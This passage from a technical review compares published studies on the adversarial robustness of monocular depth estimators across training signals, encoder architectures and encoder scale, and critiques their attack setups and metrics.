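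Both papers also report a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full budget in the direction of the gradient. It raised the error of the lidar-trained networks to between 2.6 and 2.8 times its clean value, but raised the error of the self-supervised networks by only 7% to 26%. The budgets were similar, at about 0.06 and 0.05 if both papers scale colours from 0 to 1. This comparison looks fairer, but it may be flawed because the papers may have computed the gradient differently. Zhang and colleagues used the error against measured depth, while Mathew and colleagues generally treated the clean prediction as the truth when building their attacks. If they did so here too, the single step had no useful gradient to follow.

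The variation within each kind of network is easier to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues changed only the encoder and kept the training signal, dataset and type of decoder the same. Under a 20-step attack, the error rose to 10.1 times its clean value for ResNet-50 and 5.4 times for ResNet-101. In a targeted attack, they tried to raise the predicted depth of nearby cars, people and riders to 100 m. The average rose from about 21 m to 79 m with ResNet-50 and 56 m with ResNet-101.

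The six networks that Mathew and colleagues attacked all learned by reconstructing images, Monodepth1 from stereo pairs and the others from video. The table shows the percentage increase in each network's error.

| Network | One perturbation for all images | A perturbation for each image | Patch covering 1% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 35 | 70 | 43 |
| DDVO | 100 | 144 | 27 |
| B2F | 31 | 98 | 18 |
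| SCSFM | 25 | 79 | 37 |
| Monodepth1 | 31 | 71 | 20 |
| Monodepth2 | 101 | 171 | 13 |

Monodepth2 was the most fragile of the six under both kinds of perturbation and the least fragile under the patch. A claim that self-supervised networks are more fragile would therefore have to specify the attack and hold despite a fourfold spread among those networks.

Of the four papers, only the one by Yamanaka and colleagues attacks both a network trained with lidar and one trained without it. They optimised patches to make the covered area appear 3 m or 150 m away, under random changes of size, rotation, brightness and perspective. The patches fooled the network trained without lidar but had a limited effect on the lidar-trained one. This agrees with the argument, but the networks also differed in encoder and decoder, and the researchers suggest that the lidar-trained network resisted because it was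 more complex. The other network was trained on pseudo-labels, the disparity maps of a stereo network, so the comparison does not test the photometric loss.

### Hardening one network with different signals

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from research on defence. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, hardened Monodepth2 and DepthHints by training them further on attacked images. Both networks had already learned from KITTI video and stereo pairs. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*.

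For each training example, the researchers pasted a picture of a car into both images of a stereo pair, in positions that matched a chosen distance of 5 to 10 m. They altered the car in one image to make it appear farther away, then corrected the network in one of three ways:

- **View synthesis.** The network predicts depth from the attacked image. The training procedure uses that depth to rebuild the clean image from its clean neighbour, and the photometric loss measures the mismatch. If the attack has pushed the car away, the rebuilt car lands in the wrong place.
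- **Pseudo-depth supervision.** The network's depth for the attacked image has to match the depth that the original network predicted for the clean one. The loss is the mean squared difference.
- **Contrastive learning.** The encoder has to produce similar features for the clean and the attacked image, without reference to depth.

The researchers combined each method with two kinds of attack during training. The first could change up to a tenth of the object's pixels by any amount, and the second was PGD with a budget of 0.1 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. For Monodepth2 trained with the first kind, the table gives the average shift in metres from the network's prediction on the clean image. The fourth column comes from an extra experiment that used measured depth instead of pseudo-depth.

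| Attack in testing | Not hardened | View synthesis | Pseudo-depth | Measured depth | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 1/5 of pixels | 8.83 | 0.34 | 1.59 | 0.98 | 2.32 |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 2.44 | 12.74 |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 6.14 | 5.11 | 20.14 |
| Patch | 2.71 | 0.39 | 1.35 | – | 6.40 |

View synthesis gave the best resistance overall. Across the two networks and eight attack settings, it was the most resistant in all 16 comparisons when training used the first kind of attack, and in 10 of 16 when training used PGD. Contrastive learning was best in the other six. However, contrastive learning with the first kind of attack left Monodepth2 more vulnerable to PGD and to the patch, which contradicts Cheng and colleagues' statement that every hardened network resisted attacks better than the original.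 It also increased the error on clean images from 2.1 m to 3.2 m, while view synthesis and pseudo-depth supervision barely changed it.

The headline comparison of 0.25 m for view synthesis with 1.18 m for supervision also exaggerates the gap, because the supervised network was trained on different examples, generated with PGD. When it is trained on the same examples as the view-synthesis network, its figure is 0.94 m.

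These results suggest that the photometric loss does not inevitably make a network fragile. Monodepth2 learned from this loss both originally and during hardening, but hardening added attacked images, and the shift under the first attack in the table fell from 6.08 m to 0.25 m.

### What limits the hardening result

Every version in the experiment began as the same self-supervised Monodepth2 or DepthHints, and the differences arose during three passes through the data with attacks included. The results therefore show which signal is best for making a self-supervised network resistant to attack through this further training. They don't show which signal produces a more resistant network in ordinary training, because the comparison includes no network trained on lidar from the start and never on attacked images.

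View synthesis may also have had an advantage because it continued the networks' original training. Cheng and colleagues explain it this way, saying that the original procedure was carefully designed for these networks. A lidar-trained network might respond better to hardening with depth labels, but they did not test one.

The losses also weight errors differently. The photometric loss is much more sensitive to a 1 m error on a nearby, textured car than to the same error in the distance. A mean squared error in metres weights both equally and includes the whole background. Since hardening used a car at 5 to 10 m, view synthesis may have done better because its loss concentrates on nearby objects. Training with a supervised loss on inverse depth would test this.

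The measured-depth column comes closest to comparing lidar with reconstruction, but its labels are uncertain. Lidar could not have measured the car, which was pasted into the scene, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain what depth they assigned to those pixels. They conclude that real labels perform much like pseudo-labels, but the shifts were 4% to 38% smaller with real labels. These shifts were still larger than with view synthesis.

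Part of view synthesis's advantage is specific to the car used in training. On that car, the attack on a tenth of the pixels shifted the depth estimates of the network hardened with pseudo-depth 3.8 times as far as those of the network hardened with view synthesis. On three other cars and a traffic barrier, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.9. View synthesis gave the smallest shift on all the cars, but contrastive learning did better on the barrier, with a shift of 0.81 m against 1.62 m for view synthesis. The three methods also ranked in the same order on indoor images, where view synthesis gave the smallest shift in all four attack settings.

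The researchers also applied attacks made on one version of Monodepth2 to the others. The table shows shifts in metres when the attack changes up to a tenth of the object's pixels. Bold entries are white-box results from the main experiment.

| Attack optimised on | Effect on original | Effect on view synthesis | Effect on pseudo-depth | Effect on contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **6.08** | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
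| View synthesis | 0.52 | **0.25** | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Pseudo-depth | 1.09 | 0.29 | **0.94** | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 2.65 | 0.22 | 0.27 | **1.75** |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that view synthesis produces a network that resists transferred attacks and whose own attacks transfer poorly. The table supports both statements, but attacks made on the original network did as much damage to the view-synthesis version as attacks made on that version itself, and attacks made on the pseudo-depth version did slightly more. A white-box attack should do more damage than a transferred one. Either any conspicuous pattern shifts this network's depth estimates by about a quarter of a metre, or the white-box attack did not find the most harmful pattern, in which case the 0.25 m figure overstates the network's resistance. A poorly optimised attack would also be expected to transfer poorly.

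Other tests also support the result. White-box PGD with a budget of 0.1 produced a shift of 1.53 m in this version, compared with 0.42 m from Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries. View synthesis also beat the other two hardening methods under Square Attack and APGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size.

### A clue from the networks before hardening

The unhardened versions of Monodepth2 and DepthHints allow a small comparison of ordinary training signals. Both networks learned from the same kind of KITTI data and received images of the same size, but DepthHints adds stereo proposals in training, which may help where the photometric loss could settle on a wrong depth. The attacks shifted DepthHints' predicted depth less than Monodepth2's in seven of the eight settings. With a tenth of the pixels changed, the shift was 3.19 m for DepthHints and 6.08 m for Monodepth2.

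This fits the idea that ambiguity in the loss causes fragility. But the advantage disappeared under the strongest PGD attack, which shifted DepthHints' depth estimates by 18.37 m and Monodepth2's by 17.10 m. A better-tuned attack had much the same effect in the 2022 vehicle-patch study. The extra signal may help the network resist weaker attacks but make little difference against the strongest ones.

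### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same encoder and decoder on the same KITTI images, once on video and once on lidar, and attack both networks in the same way. No known study from 2025 or 2026 does this, although one may exist. The existing comparisons all change something besides the training signal. RoboDepth tested its self-supervised networks outdoors and its supervised networks indoors, and the lidar and video versions of md4all have different architectures.

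*OpenDepth* trains a network on images damaged by simulated bad conditions and compares two training targets, the true depth and the network's own prediction for the clean image. The backbone, the damage and the other losses stay the same. Training on true depth gave lower errors on all four test sets of difficult conditions, with the largest gains at night, when the prediction for the clean image is itself unreliable. This is consistent with the hardening experiment, where measured depth also worked better than pseudo-depth. However, *OpenDepth* tests natural damage rather than adversarial attacks, and neither of its targets comes from view synthesis.

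*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) attacks networks that divide an image into labelled regions, and scores them by the overlap between predicted and true regions. The networks use encoders with supervised or self-supervised pretraining. In one set of results, the supervised encoder scored highest under attack, at 18.7 compared with 12.0 to 16.7 for seven self-supervised encoders. In another, it scored lowest, at 16.5 compared with 18.8 to 20.5. The two sets differ in whether the encoder was frozen or kept learning during training for the new task. "Self-supervised" here refers to methods that learn general image features, not to reconstruction from depth, but the reversal is a reason to hold the fine-tuning procedure constant in a depth experiment too.

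For depth, Monodepth2's ResNet-18 would be convenient, with the same ImageNet weights, image size and output format in both versions. Several training runs with different random seeds would show how much fragility varies by chance. The usual conditions for a fair comparison would also apply, such as tuning each attack to each network.

Two further versions of the network would help explain any gap. One would be trained with the photometric loss only at pixels with a lidar measurement, to separate the effect of sparse labels from that of the loss. The other would be trained on dense pseudo-depth predicted by the video-trained network, to keep much of that network's knowledge of depth without the photometric loss. Placing patches of equal size on textured and uniform surfaces would then test the one premise that still lacks direct evidence.

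## Architecture: convolutional networks and transformers trained alike

Chawla and colleagues trained convolutional and transformer encoders on the same driving video with the same photometric loss. The transformers were much more robust to noise, blur and bad weather. They were also more robust to adversarial attacks, but usually by a smaller margin, and the main attack was probably too weak to show how fragile either type is. In studies of patch attacks on other depth networks, some found transformers more robust and others found convolutional networks more robust.

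### Dilution and capture

Both the case for transformers and the case against them start from the way self-attention mixes information. The network computes three vectors from each token $j$: a key $k_j$, a value $v_j$ and a query $q_j$. Token $i$ then receives

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. An image of 640 by 192 pixels gives 480 tokens. If attention is spread evenly, each token supplies 1/480 of the mixture, so damage to one square barely changes the others. Chawla and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, saying that a transformer can correct for a local disturbance by using the rest of the scene.

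However, the weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the image, so an attacker can change them. Suppose the attacker controls one square and, for every query, raises the score of its key above all the others by $s$. The square's share of the mixture becomes $e^s/(e^s+479)$, which is 0.2% at $s=0$, about 50% at $s=6.2$ and 90% at $s=8.4$. That one square then largely determines what every token in the image receives. A convolutional layer's filters are the same for every image, so an attacker cannot change them in this way.

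Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed that this can happen in image classifiers and that ordinary attacks tend to miss it. In the transformers they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so PGD treats the weights as nearly constant. Their attack adds a term that directly rewards similarity between the queries and the key of the attacked square.

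The attack used a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner. Under plain PGD, the high-resolution version of DeiT-B, a transformer, was correct on 58.8% of images and the convolutional ResNet-50 on 55.1%. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, lowered these figures to 41.7% and 49.0%. A test with plain PGD can therefore make a transformer look more robust than a convolutional network when it isn't. The attention term made little further difference to DeiT-B, but it cut the accuracy of another transformer, the high-resolution ViT-B, from 13.2% to as low as 1.9%.

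### Classifiers with matched training

A gap in robustness between two architectures can also come from how they were trained. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) used the same recipe to train DeiT-small and ResNet-50, which are similar in size and in accuracy on clean images. They then altered some of the 196 patches in each image, using either natural corruption or an optimised pattern, and counted how many images each network misclassified.

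| Damage | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption, 96 squares | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption, all 196 squares | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Optimised pattern, 1 square | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Optimised pattern, 2 squares | 59.3% | 95.4% |

DeiT gave less attention to naturally corrupted squares and more to optimised ones, so attention seems to protect it from natural corruption but make it more vulnerable to attack. The patches matched DeiT's token grid exactly, which gave the attacker complete control of a token and may have exaggerated this vulnerability. With larger patches, DeiT was still easier to fool than the convolutional network, until both failed on every image.

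*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a similar comparison that Bai and colleagues made in 2021. When the convolutional network was trained with the transformer's data augmentation and optimiser settings, the two became equally robust to PGD, to a stronger automated attack and to patches made from textures. The transformer remained better on corrupted and unfamiliar images. The two experiments gave different results for patches, perhaps because they used different kinds, but in both the transformer had an advantage under natural damage that did not extend to attacks.

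### The same photometric loss with different encoders

For depth, Chawla and colleagues compared Monodepth2 with a ResNet-101 encoder against a network with a DeiT-base encoder and a decoder adapted from DPT. The comparison is still relevant because most networks that predict depth directly, without an image generator, now pair a transformer encoder with a convolutional decoder, according to *PXDepth* (2026).

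Both networks started from ImageNet weights and were trained for 20 epochs on 39,810 KITTI images at the same resolution. The researchers also tried both architectures for the camera-motion network, training each combination three times and averaging the errors. In a further test, they used the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), which cuts the image into overlapping patches and reduces the resolution in stages, as a convolutional network does.

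The untargeted attack was PGD. The table gives the RMSE in metres on KITTI, with $\varepsilon$ on the 0 to 255 colour scale. The corruption column averages over 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity.

| Depth network | Motion network | Clean | Corruption | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 | 4.86 | 7.68 | 5.74 | 6.74 | 7.19 | 7.88 |
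| ResNet-101 | DeiT | 4.81 | 7.71 | 5.60 | 6.47 | 6.89 | 7.79 |
| DeiT | ResNet-101 | 4.77 | 5.89 | 5.57 | 6.74 | 7.30 | 7.85 |
| DeiT | DeiT | 4.78 | 5.92 | 5.48 | 6.49 | 6.97 | 7.46 |
| PVT | PVT | 4.54 | – | 4.79 | 5.20 | 5.44 | 5.75 |

With the same architecture in both roles, the strongest attack raised the error by 62% for ResNet-101, 56% for DeiT and 27% for PVT. DeiT was therefore only slightly more robust than the convolutional ResNet-101.

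The gap was wider on DDAD, a driving dataset with depths up to 250 m. The researchers tested robustness on 11 of its 50 test sequences.

| Network | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 13.295 | 14.057 | 16.008 | 19.236 | 22.379 |
| DeiT | 13.195 | 13.428 | 14.294 | 15.553 | 18.379 |

At $\varepsilon=16$ the attack added 9.1 m to the convolutional network's error and 5.2 m to the transformer's. The difference in metres grows with the strength of the attack, as Chawla and colleagues note, but the ratio of the convolutional network's added error to the transformer's falls from 3.3 at $\varepsilon=1$ to 1.8 at $\varepsilon=16$.

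They also ran a targeted attack to make each network predict a mirrored or upside-down version of its own clean depth map. Averaged over budgets of 1, 2 and 4, the transformer's RMSE was 7% lower than the convolutional network's for mirrored targets (7.39 m against 7.91 m) and 8% lower for upside-down ones (6.80 m against 7.35 m). Under natural corruption, the transformer's RMSE was 23% lower. The increase over clean error was 60% smaller for the transformer under natural corruption, but only 15% smaller with mirrored targets and 19% smaller with upside-down ones.

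Even this targeted advantage shrank when the networks also had to learn the camera's focal length and optical centre. The gaps fell to 2% and 4%, mostly because the convolutional network became more resistant. The gap under natural corruption remained 23%.

The DeiT transformer did worse than the convolutional ResNet-101 on only one of the 15 corruptions, zoom blur, with an error of 6.95 m against 6.59 m. Its largest advantages were on defocus blur, snow and low contrast. Snow raised ResNet-101's error to 10.88 m and DeiT's to 6.99 m.

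### The part played by the motion network

The four combinations on KITTI allow a stricter comparison, because two pairs differ only in the depth network. With a convolutional motion network, replacing ResNet-101 with DeiT as the depth network cut the corruption error from 7.68 m to 5.89 m. The replacement gave no benefit under the stronger attacks. The errors were equal at $\varepsilon=4$, slightly higher for the transformer at 8, and nearly equal at 16.

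By contrast, changing only the motion network did not improve robustness to natural corruption, but it lowered the convolutional depth network's error at every attack strength, by 0.30 m at $\varepsilon=8$. This is surprising at first, because the motion network plays no part in predicting depth from a single image.

Two explanations are plausible. Because the networks train together, a different motion network may lead to a depth network with different weaknesses. The attack may also be responsible, because its loss depends on the estimated camera motion. Changing the motion network therefore changes the gradient that the attacker follows, even if the depth network is equally fragile. Attacking each depth network with a loss that does not involve motion could separate the two explanations.

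Until then, the KITTI results are good evidence that a transformer depth encoder helps against natural corruption, but weak evidence that it helps against PGD. On DDAD, Chawla and colleagues tested only the fully convolutional and fully transformer versions, so the larger gap there could come partly from the motion network.

### An attack on the wrong quantity

The untargeted attack maximised the photometric training loss rather than the depth error itself. Depth errors on evenly coloured surfaces and distant objects barely affect that loss, so an attacker following its gradient has little reason to disturb depth there. The attacked frame is also the image that the reconstruction has to match. Unless the comparison used a clean copy, the attacker could raise the loss by changing the frame's colours without changing the depth at all.

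Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attacked lidar-trained networks using the same dataset, budget and number of steps, but maximised the depth error instead of the photometric loss. Their attack raised the error of a ResNet-101 network to 5.4 times its clean value, compared with 1.6 times here. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because the networks also differ in training signal and decoder. But the difference is large enough to cast doubt on whether the photometric attack came close to the worst case.

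The evaluation may also miss some of the damage, because Chawla and colleagues rescale each depth map before computing the error. If they refitted the scale after the attack, the error would not include a uniform change in depth.

The attack took $\min(\varepsilon+4,\lceil1.25\,\varepsilon\rceil)$ steps of size 1, which gives 2 steps at $\varepsilon=1$, 5 at $\varepsilon=4$ and 20 at $\varepsilon=16$. At $\varepsilon=4$, a pixel that moves in the wrong direction once can end at most 3 units from its original value, so there is almost no room to correct a wrong step. The paper does not report whether more steps would have increased the error.

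The targeted attack avoids the first problem because it uses the gradient of a depth error. But it had the same small budgets, and it pushed depth towards a mirrored map instead of maximizing the error. Many roads are roughly symmetric, so a network could reproduce a mirrored depth map almost perfectly and still have only a moderate error.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* tests transformers more directly. Its PGD attack, run on 648 indoor images, uses the absolute difference between predicted and true depth as its loss. But the paper includes no convolutional network for comparison. Neither this attack nor those of Chawla and colleagues include a term aimed at attention, so they could miss the weakness that Lovisotto and colleagues found in classifiers.

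### Large differences within each architecture

Chawla and colleagues attribute the transformers' robustness to their global view of the scene. A global view would help more against a local disturbance than against PGD, which changes pixels across the whole image and leaves no clean regions to rely on. It also does not explain PVT's advantage over DeiT. At $\varepsilon=16$, PVT's error was 1.71 m lower than DeiT's, while DeiT's was only 0.42 m lower than ResNet-101's. The researchers suggest that PVT's overlapping patches and gradual reduction in resolution preserve local continuity. Both features make PVT more like a convolutional network.

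*Image Masking for Robust Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Chawla, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory, shows that a convolutional network can also outperform a transformer. The paper applied the photometric attack to PackNet, a video-trained network built from 3D convolutions. It also introduced MIMDepth, which uses the same DeiT architecture as before but hides blocks covering a quarter of the image from the depth network during training. The network still has to predict depth for the whole image.

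The table gives errors in metres. For the covered-squares column, the researchers replaced a random quarter of the image with its average colour and measured the error only on the uncovered pixels.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Random squares covered | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, ResNet-101 | 4.86 | 9.13 | 5.88 | 5.74 | 6.74 | 7.88 |
| PackNet | 4.79 | 8.68 | 6.24 | 4.90 | 5.44 | 6.94 |
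| DeiT | 4.78 | 6.08 | 5.04 | 5.48 | 6.49 | 7.46 |
| MIMDepth (DeiT with masking) | 4.76 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 4.88 | 5.16 | 5.82 |

PackNet had a lower error than the ordinary DeiT network at every attack strength. At $\varepsilon=1$, the attack added 0.12 m to PackNet's error and 0.69 m to DeiT's. But PackNet was much worse under noise, and the worst of the four when squares covered part of the image.

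The covered squares provide the most direct support for the dilution argument in depth estimation. Covering a quarter of the image disturbed predictions for the rest much less in the two transformers than in the two convolutional networks. But the squares were plain patches of average colour, not optimised to draw attention, and the matched classifiers show that a model can resist plain patches without resisting optimised ones.

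Masking reduced DeiT's error under the strongest attack by 1.64 m, almost four times the difference between DeiT and ResNet-101. It adds only one vector of 768 numbers to the network during training and changes nothing in the network at test time. A training procedure can therefore affect this measure of robustness more than the choice between convolution and self-attention.

Such effects could also influence the comparison between ResNet-101 and DeiT. The networks share a loss and a dataset, but they have different decoders, optimisers and learning rates. DeiT's pretraining on ImageNet also normally involves heavy data augmentation, which the original ResNet recipe lacks. Gu and colleagues trained their own ResNets for this reason. Researchers running a matched experiment on depth would have to do the same before they could attribute the remaining gap to self-attention.

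### Patches that spread across an object

Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2024), in *SSAP*, tested a patch attack on MIMDepth, the network that had done best under the photometric attack. They compared it with three convolutional networks, all trained without measured depth. An object detector finds the cars or pedestrians in each training image, and the attack puts the patch in the middle of each one. The attacker wants the whole object to take on a false depth, and minimises

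$$L_{\text{depth}}=L_{\text{patch}}^2+L_{\text{rest}}$$

where the two terms measure the distance from the false depth under the patch and on the rest of the object. The second term matters because an attack can otherwise do well by changing only the pixels it covers. On Monodepth2, the combined loss affected 99% of the object, compared with 53% when the attacker used only the pixels under the patch.

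Over 100 KITTI scenes, the mean depth error was 0.59 for MIMDepth, 0.55 for Monodepth2 and 0.53 for both DepthHints and ManyDepth. The patch affected at least 98% of the object on every network. Masking and a transformer encoder therefore do not protect a depth network in general. The results do not show that transformers are more fragile, because the differences are small and the paper gives no error bars.

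The units also make the ranking doubtful. Guesmi and colleagues normalise disparity so that the farthest point in the image is 0 and the nearest is 1. If a patch makes an object vanish into the far background, the error equals the object's normalised disparity before the attack. Since the patch hid nearly all the objects, the scores may largely reflect how near each network predicted them to be before the attack.

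For the same reason, the paper is wrong to suggest that an error of 0.59 means a car 90 m away appears to be about 143 m away. In a scene with depths from 5 to 100 m, that car has a normalised disparity of only about 0.006, which cannot fall by 0.59.

### Patches disguised as pictures on a wall

Largely the same researchers found the opposite order in indoor scenes with *SAAM*, a patch that resembles a painting or poster. Their four networks happen to cover every combination of two architectures and two kinds of training signal. DiverseDepth is a convolutional network trained on lidar and web stereo images. The table gives the mean depth error for a patch that covers 5% of the image.

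| Encoder | Trained on video | Trained on depth targets |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Monodepth2: 0.59 | DiverseDepth: 0.62 |
| Transformer | MIMDepth: 0.47 | GLPN: 0.49 |

The two architectures differ by 0.12 or 0.13, and the two training signals by only 0.02 or 0.03. The transformers also had lower errors with three smaller patches and in a targeted version of the attack. This is only a hint that architecture matters more than the training signal for this kind of patch, because there was just one network for each combination of architecture and training signal. The networks also learned from different datasets, and *SAAM* does not mention retraining the two video-trained networks for indoor scenes.

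*SSAP* measures the error over the whole object, while *SAAM* measures it only under the patch. The *SAAM* loss also ignores everything outside the patch, so the attacker gains nothing by disturbing the depth estimate elsewhere. A transformer that uses the surrounding wall to estimate the depth of a poster could do well on the *SAAM* test and still fail when an attacker optimises the patch to influence its surroundings. That would explain why the two papers' results for MIMDepth differ, but the attacks also differ in camouflage, location and type of scene.

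### A patch in simulated drone flights

Researchers working on drone navigation found a much larger advantage for a transformer. They fine-tuned the hybrid version of DPT on Mid-Air, a set of synthetic images from low-altitude drone flights, and trained a convolutional network with a ResNet-50 encoder on the same images. They optimised a separate circular patch against each network and varied its size, angle and position. The loss was the relative depth error over the whole image, so the optimisation favoured patches that caused errors across the image.

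For pixels up to 80 m away, the patch raised the convolutional network's RMSE from 8.83 m to 15.62 m, or 77%. DPT's rose from 7.92 m to 8.78 m, or 11%. On most images, DPT's depth map changed noticeably only in the area the patch covered. The exceptions were mainly scenes full of fog or snow, where depth was already hard to estimate.

The researchers chose the attack's loss and settings for DPT by random search, then used the same configuration on the convolutional network. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from an attack that was poorly tuned only for DPT. But the search covered ordinary depth losses and included no term for attention, and the selected attack may have been far from the strongest possible.

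DPT was also pretrained on a large mixture of depth datasets before it was trained on Mid-Air, while the convolutional network had only ImageNet pretraining. The hybrid DPT contains its own convolutional network, a ResNet-50. Because the experiment compares a large pretrained depth network with a smaller one trained mainly on a single dataset, either the data or the transformer layers could account for the difference.

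### How far the patch results conflict

The drone and *SSAP* results do not directly contradict each other, because they measure different effects. *SSAP* measures depth error on the object that carries the patch, so the patch only has to affect nearby pixels. In the drone study, the patch can appear in many places, and its effect is averaged over the whole image. An attack could completely distort the depth of one car and still barely change the error of the whole image.

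These results give little basis for ranking the two architectures overall, which is consistent with the road-marking study, where transformers had both the highest and the lowest scores. Transformers' advantage under natural corruption is well supported. Their advantage under norm-bounded attacks holds for the attacks that Chawla and colleagues used, but could shrink or reverse under stronger ones, as it did for one of the classifiers that Lovisotto and colleagues tested.

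A better test could use existing methods and the code that Chawla and colleagues have published. It would attack their ResNet-101, DeiT and PVT networks with a loss on depth itself, add steps until the error stopped rising, and include an attention term for the transformers. Placing the same patches on an object and at increasing distances from it would show how far a disturbance spreads through each network.

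## Scale and shared pretrained encoders

The transformer in the drone study was larger than the convolutional model and was trained on far more depth data, so either difference could explain the resistance that people attribute to "scale". For a depth foundation model, "scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount and variety of depth data, and the encoder's pretraining before any training on depth. Few attacks separate these factors. The closest used DINOv2 encoders, and their results give no consistent evidence that a larger or better-pretrained encoder makes depth estimation harder to attack.

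### What each part of scale could change

Extra parameters do not by themselves make a network more or less sensitive to small perturbations. The damage depends on the gradient of the predicted depth with respect to the pixels, and a large network can represent both smooth and jagged functions. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on the training images, but not stable predictions when those images change slightly. Larger encoders do produce longer feature vectors, with 384 numbers per token in the small DINOv2 and 1,536 in the giant one. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, suggest that longer vectors are harder to disrupt.

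Training on varied depth data could make attacks on a single cue less effective. A network trained on kitchens and forests as well as streets is less likely to depend on lane markings, and Depth Anything's low MRSR under the road patch is consistent with this. But its 62 million ordinary photographs contain no optimised perturbations, so training on them may not protect against attacks that use such perturbations. Attacking both the original MiDaS and the version that Ranftl and colleagues retrained on a larger mixture could isolate the effect of data, since the architecture is the same, but nobody appears to have done this.

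Pretraining shapes the features the decoder uses, so a weakness in those features may carry over to the depth network. Because DINOv2's weights are public, an attacker can also compute the encoder's gradients in advance, without having seen the depth system that uses it.

### Attacking features without the decoder

Write the depth network as $h(f(x))$, with encoder $f$ and decoder $h$. An attacker who has only the encoder can look for

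$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2$$

with the same small gradient steps as in PGD. This takes no depth labels and no decoder. It does take a random starting point, like any attack that maximises the distance from a clean output.

Pulfer and colleagues measure the change in features by angle instead of distance. They minimise the cosine similarity between $f(x+\delta)-\mu$ and $f(x)-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average feature vector over a set of images. In some encoders, the features of all images share a large component that would give even unrelated images a high cosine similarity. Subtracting $\mu$ removes this component.

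The damage also depends on which tokens the attack targets. DINOv2 returns a patch token for each square of the image and a class token that summarises the whole image. Depth estimators predict a value for each pixel, so the patch tokens are the natural target. Pulfer and colleagues tested segmentation, which also labels every pixel, but not depth. On the small DINOv2, attacking the class token cut the overlap with the true regions from 81.4% to 19.2%, and attacking the patch tokens cut it to 11.6%. An attack with full access to the segmentation head cut it to 9.2%. The budget was 8/255, and the typical change was about 2.5 of 255 colour levels.

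A feature attack should damage depth less than an attack that uses the decoder. If the features move by $\Delta z$, the depth map changes by about $J_h\,\Delta z$, where $J_h$ contains the decoder's derivatives. A feature attack makes $\Delta z$ large without using $J_h$, so some of that change may be in directions that have little effect on depth.

DPT decoders, including the one in Depth Anything, read several layers of the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks on the last layer worked best and attacks on some middle layers worst, but their segmentation head read only the last layer. A perturbation chosen to disrupt that layer may leave more usable information in the earlier ones. Results from such heads could therefore overstate how much a feature attack would degrade Depth Anything's predictions.

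### DINOv2 in two sizes

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of attack on depth estimation. One attack maximised the distance between clean and attacked patch tokens, and the other maximised the depth training loss. They froze each encoder, trained a single linear layer to predict depth from its last-layer tokens, and tested on the indoor images of NYU Depth V2. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps of 2/255 from a random start.

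Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, went after self-attention instead. Let $A$ be the last layer's attention weights on the clean image and $A'$ the weights on the attacked one. Their attack minimises

$$\mathcal L_{atn}=\sum_{\text{heads}}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r,c}A_{rc}A'_{rc}$$

over the $n$ patch tokens. The sum is small when tokens that used to receive much attention now receive little. The budget is again 8/255, but the attack runs for 250 steps.

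The table combines the two sets of results, as RMSE in metres.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack on features | Attack on attention | Attack on depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small (21 million parameters) | 0.49 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| DINOv2 base (86 million) | 0.46 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.74 |
| DINO base, the earlier version | 0.61 | 1.28 | – | 1.79 |
| DINO base, hardened | 0.68 | 0.92 | – | 1.71 |

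Silva and colleagues cite Kowalczuk and colleagues for the depth attack and report the same errors as they do, both on clean images and under that attack, so the two sets of results probably come from a single measurement.

The base model has four times as many parameters as the small one, and its error rose less under two of the three attacks. The feature attack added 0.83 m to the base model's error and 1.05 m to the small model's. The attention attack also added less to the base model's error, by a smaller margin. The depth attack, which did the most damage, added slightly more to the base model's error (2.28 m against 2.11 m). Each encoder had only one trained head and the results have no error bars, so differences of this size are weak evidence that scale helps or hurts robustness.

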